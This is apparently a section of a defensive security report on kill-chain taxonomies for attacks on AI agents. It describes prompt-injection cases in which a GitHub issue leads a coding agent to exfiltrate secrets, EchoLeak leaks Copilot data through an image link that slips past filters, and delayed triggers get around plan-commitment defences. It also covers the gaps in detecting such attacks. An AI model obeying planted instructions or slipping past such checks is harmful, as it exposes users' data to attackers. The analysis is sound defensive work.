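The security vendor Pillar Security says in its article *The AI Kill Chain* that the stages of a kill chain can merge in attacks on AI systems. An attacker can combine reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery in a single prompt, file or web page, and exploitation begins as soon as the model reads it. Pillar Security therefore reduces Lockheed Martin's seven phases to a "four-step" chain, but it defines only three steps: initial access, execution, and a cascade of tool calls. The fourth is presumably the impact.

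In its example, a developer has a coding agent open a GitHub issue that contains malicious instructions. The agent then reads a local file of secrets and sends the contents to the attacker's domain. (Pillar Security labels the impact Resource Hijacking, which is ATT&CK's term for using a victim's computing power. Nothing in the example does that.)

The attacker only has to post the issue, so the stages have collapsed into one from the attacker's side. But the agent still makes three tool calls in a fixed order to open the issue, read the file and contact the domain. Software outside the model handles each call, so the company could prevent the theft by blocking the agent's access to files that contain secrets or by limiting which domains it can contact.

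Some attacks leave fewer opportunities to stop them. EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. According to *SoK*, the assistant retrieved the email automatically, and the attack made it include an image link in its reply. The data leaked when the image loaded through an address that the application allowed. Copilot read the instructions and leaked the data in a single reply, with no separate tool call to send it. Copilot had a filter that removed links from replies, but it missed this link's format.

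Attackers also sometimes spread an attack out over time on purpose. One defence has the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the planted instruction takes effect only when the user sends their next ordinary message, such as a thank-you. A defender who assumed that the whole attack happens at once would look for the harm in the wrong part of the conversation.

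Brodt and colleagues can fairly answer that they never claimed a strict order, since they present their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". But that means no attack can count as evidence against the chain, and seeing one stage is little help in predicting the next.

Defenders can still rely on the order the product itself imposes. An agent can't send a file before reading it or follow a stored instruction before something has stored it.

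### Actions that look normal in the logs

Matching an attack to a taxonomy requires a record of what happened. A log of tool calls shows what an agent did, but often not why. In the file-summary example from the section on privilege escalation, the assistant read a finance record and sent an email, and the employee's permissions allowed both.

Ordinary security products have a similar weakness. According to Virkud and colleagues, detection rules usually describe isolated events, so they can miss an attack that is visible only as a sequence. Of the 53 techniques without a rule, four would require tracing how one event led to another (provenance tracing), and nine others depend on which services a customer uses. Both problems are probably worse for agents. For example, emailing a stranger is routine for an assistant that answers customers but alarming for one that handles payroll.

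Attacks through agents may still be detectable. Pillar Security stresses that its example attack runs without human oversight, but this is a vendor's account of its own demonstration, and it reports no test of whether monitoring software would have detected the attack. Such software might have detected it, because the stolen secrets leave through DNS, and Pillar Security labels this step with an ATT&CK technique for which both Splunk and Elastic have rules. However, this doesn't show whether those rules would fire on traffic from an agent.

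The independent evidence consists mainly of individual failures. In EchoLeak, the attacker wrote the email as if to a human reader, so a classifier meant to catch injections missed it. *SoK* also lists an attack from April 2026 that stole the access token of GitHub's Copilot agent despite three runtime defences. These cases show that particular defences can fail, but they don't provide a detection rate. There seems to be no independent figure for how often monitoring products catch an agent that misuses valid permissions.

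Logs would help more if they recorded which outside text was in the context window before each call, because an analyst could then see that the email followed a supplier's file. SEAgent's graph of information flows records this. Virkud and colleagues similarly suggest that software could choose the technique label when an alert fires, based on the surrounding activity, instead of attaching a fixed label to the rule. That would suit jailbreaks, whose tactic depends on what the attacker does next.

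But a fuller record doesn't make rare attacks easy to pick out. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions a day after reading outside text, and one of them is malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Companies could reduce false alarms by sharing what causes them, since many causes are the same everywhere. Virkud and colleagues know of no security product that collects such feedback systematically.

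### Catalogues that keep changing

MITRE revises both catalogues regularly, so a coverage score can change even if the defences don't. Carbon Black's 105 techniques were 55% of the 191 in ATT&CK in 2022. They would be 46% of the 227 in version 20, even if MITRE had kept all of them. ATLAS has grown faster. A team with controls for 60 of the 66 techniques listed in September 2025 would have had 91% coverage, but the same 60 would be 59% of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 release.

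A change in what a label means is harder to notice. MITRE split Defense Evasion, which had been the largest tactic in the version that Virkud and colleagues used, with 42 techniques. An incident report from 2025 might use the tactic's old identifier, TA0005, for an attacker who switched off antivirus software. Someone who looks up TA0005 today will find only Stealth, a tactic about hiding, and no sign of the mismatch.

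Old trend lines have the same problem. If a company's reports give only monthly totals of Defense Evasion alerts, it has to go back to the individual alerts to split those totals between Stealth and Defense Impairment.

Criticism of the catalogues also goes out of date. In early 2024, ATLAS had no tactics for command and control or lateral movement. As of 2026 it has both, so criticism that they are missing applies only to older releases.

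Freezing the catalogues would be worse, because a team still using the September 2025 release of ATLAS would have no entry for tool poisoning, one of the few agent-only techniques with evidence of real use.

Teams can avoid most of the damage by including each technique's identifier and the catalogue release in their reports. If MITRE later rearranges the columns, software can look up where each technique now belongs. The lookup fails if MITRE has merged or withdrawn the technique, and someone then has to reread the original incident report. Teams should also compare coverage scores only when the scores refer to the same release.

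### Harm that has no column

Every tactic in ATT&CK and ATLAS is an attacker's goal, so neither has a place for harm without an attacker. In a scenario by Van hamme and colleagues, a booking agent cancels paid reservations by mistake. The damage fits under Impact, where ATLAS has an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools, but filing the accident there would imply that someone had manipulated the agent. The company might then buy a prompt injection filter, which would not have prevented the mistake.

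A company may be misled if it treats a completed attack matrix as a full risk assessment, because a catalogue of attacks can't reasonably include every way software goes wrong. Other lists, such as OWASP's, cover some of the rest, and some controls help against both attacks and accidental failures. Read-only access to bookings, for example, would stop both an attacker and a confused agent from cancelling them.

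The taxonomies also leave out some attacks. Brodt and colleagues define promptware to exclude conventional software exploits, such as those that corrupt an application's memory, because a prompt doesn't start them. The exclusion applies even if the outcome is the same. This definition is clear, but a team that relied only on the promptware chain would overlook attacks such as the one that changed OpenClaw's configuration through its local gateway.

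These taxonomies are most likely to omit new attacks. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception about ATT&CK is that it covers all attack techniques and behaviour. It contains only what others have repeatedly verified, so it may lack the latest methods of well-funded intruders. ATLAS should be quicker to add new attacks because it accepts researchers' demonstrations, but someone still has to think of an attack and publish it first.
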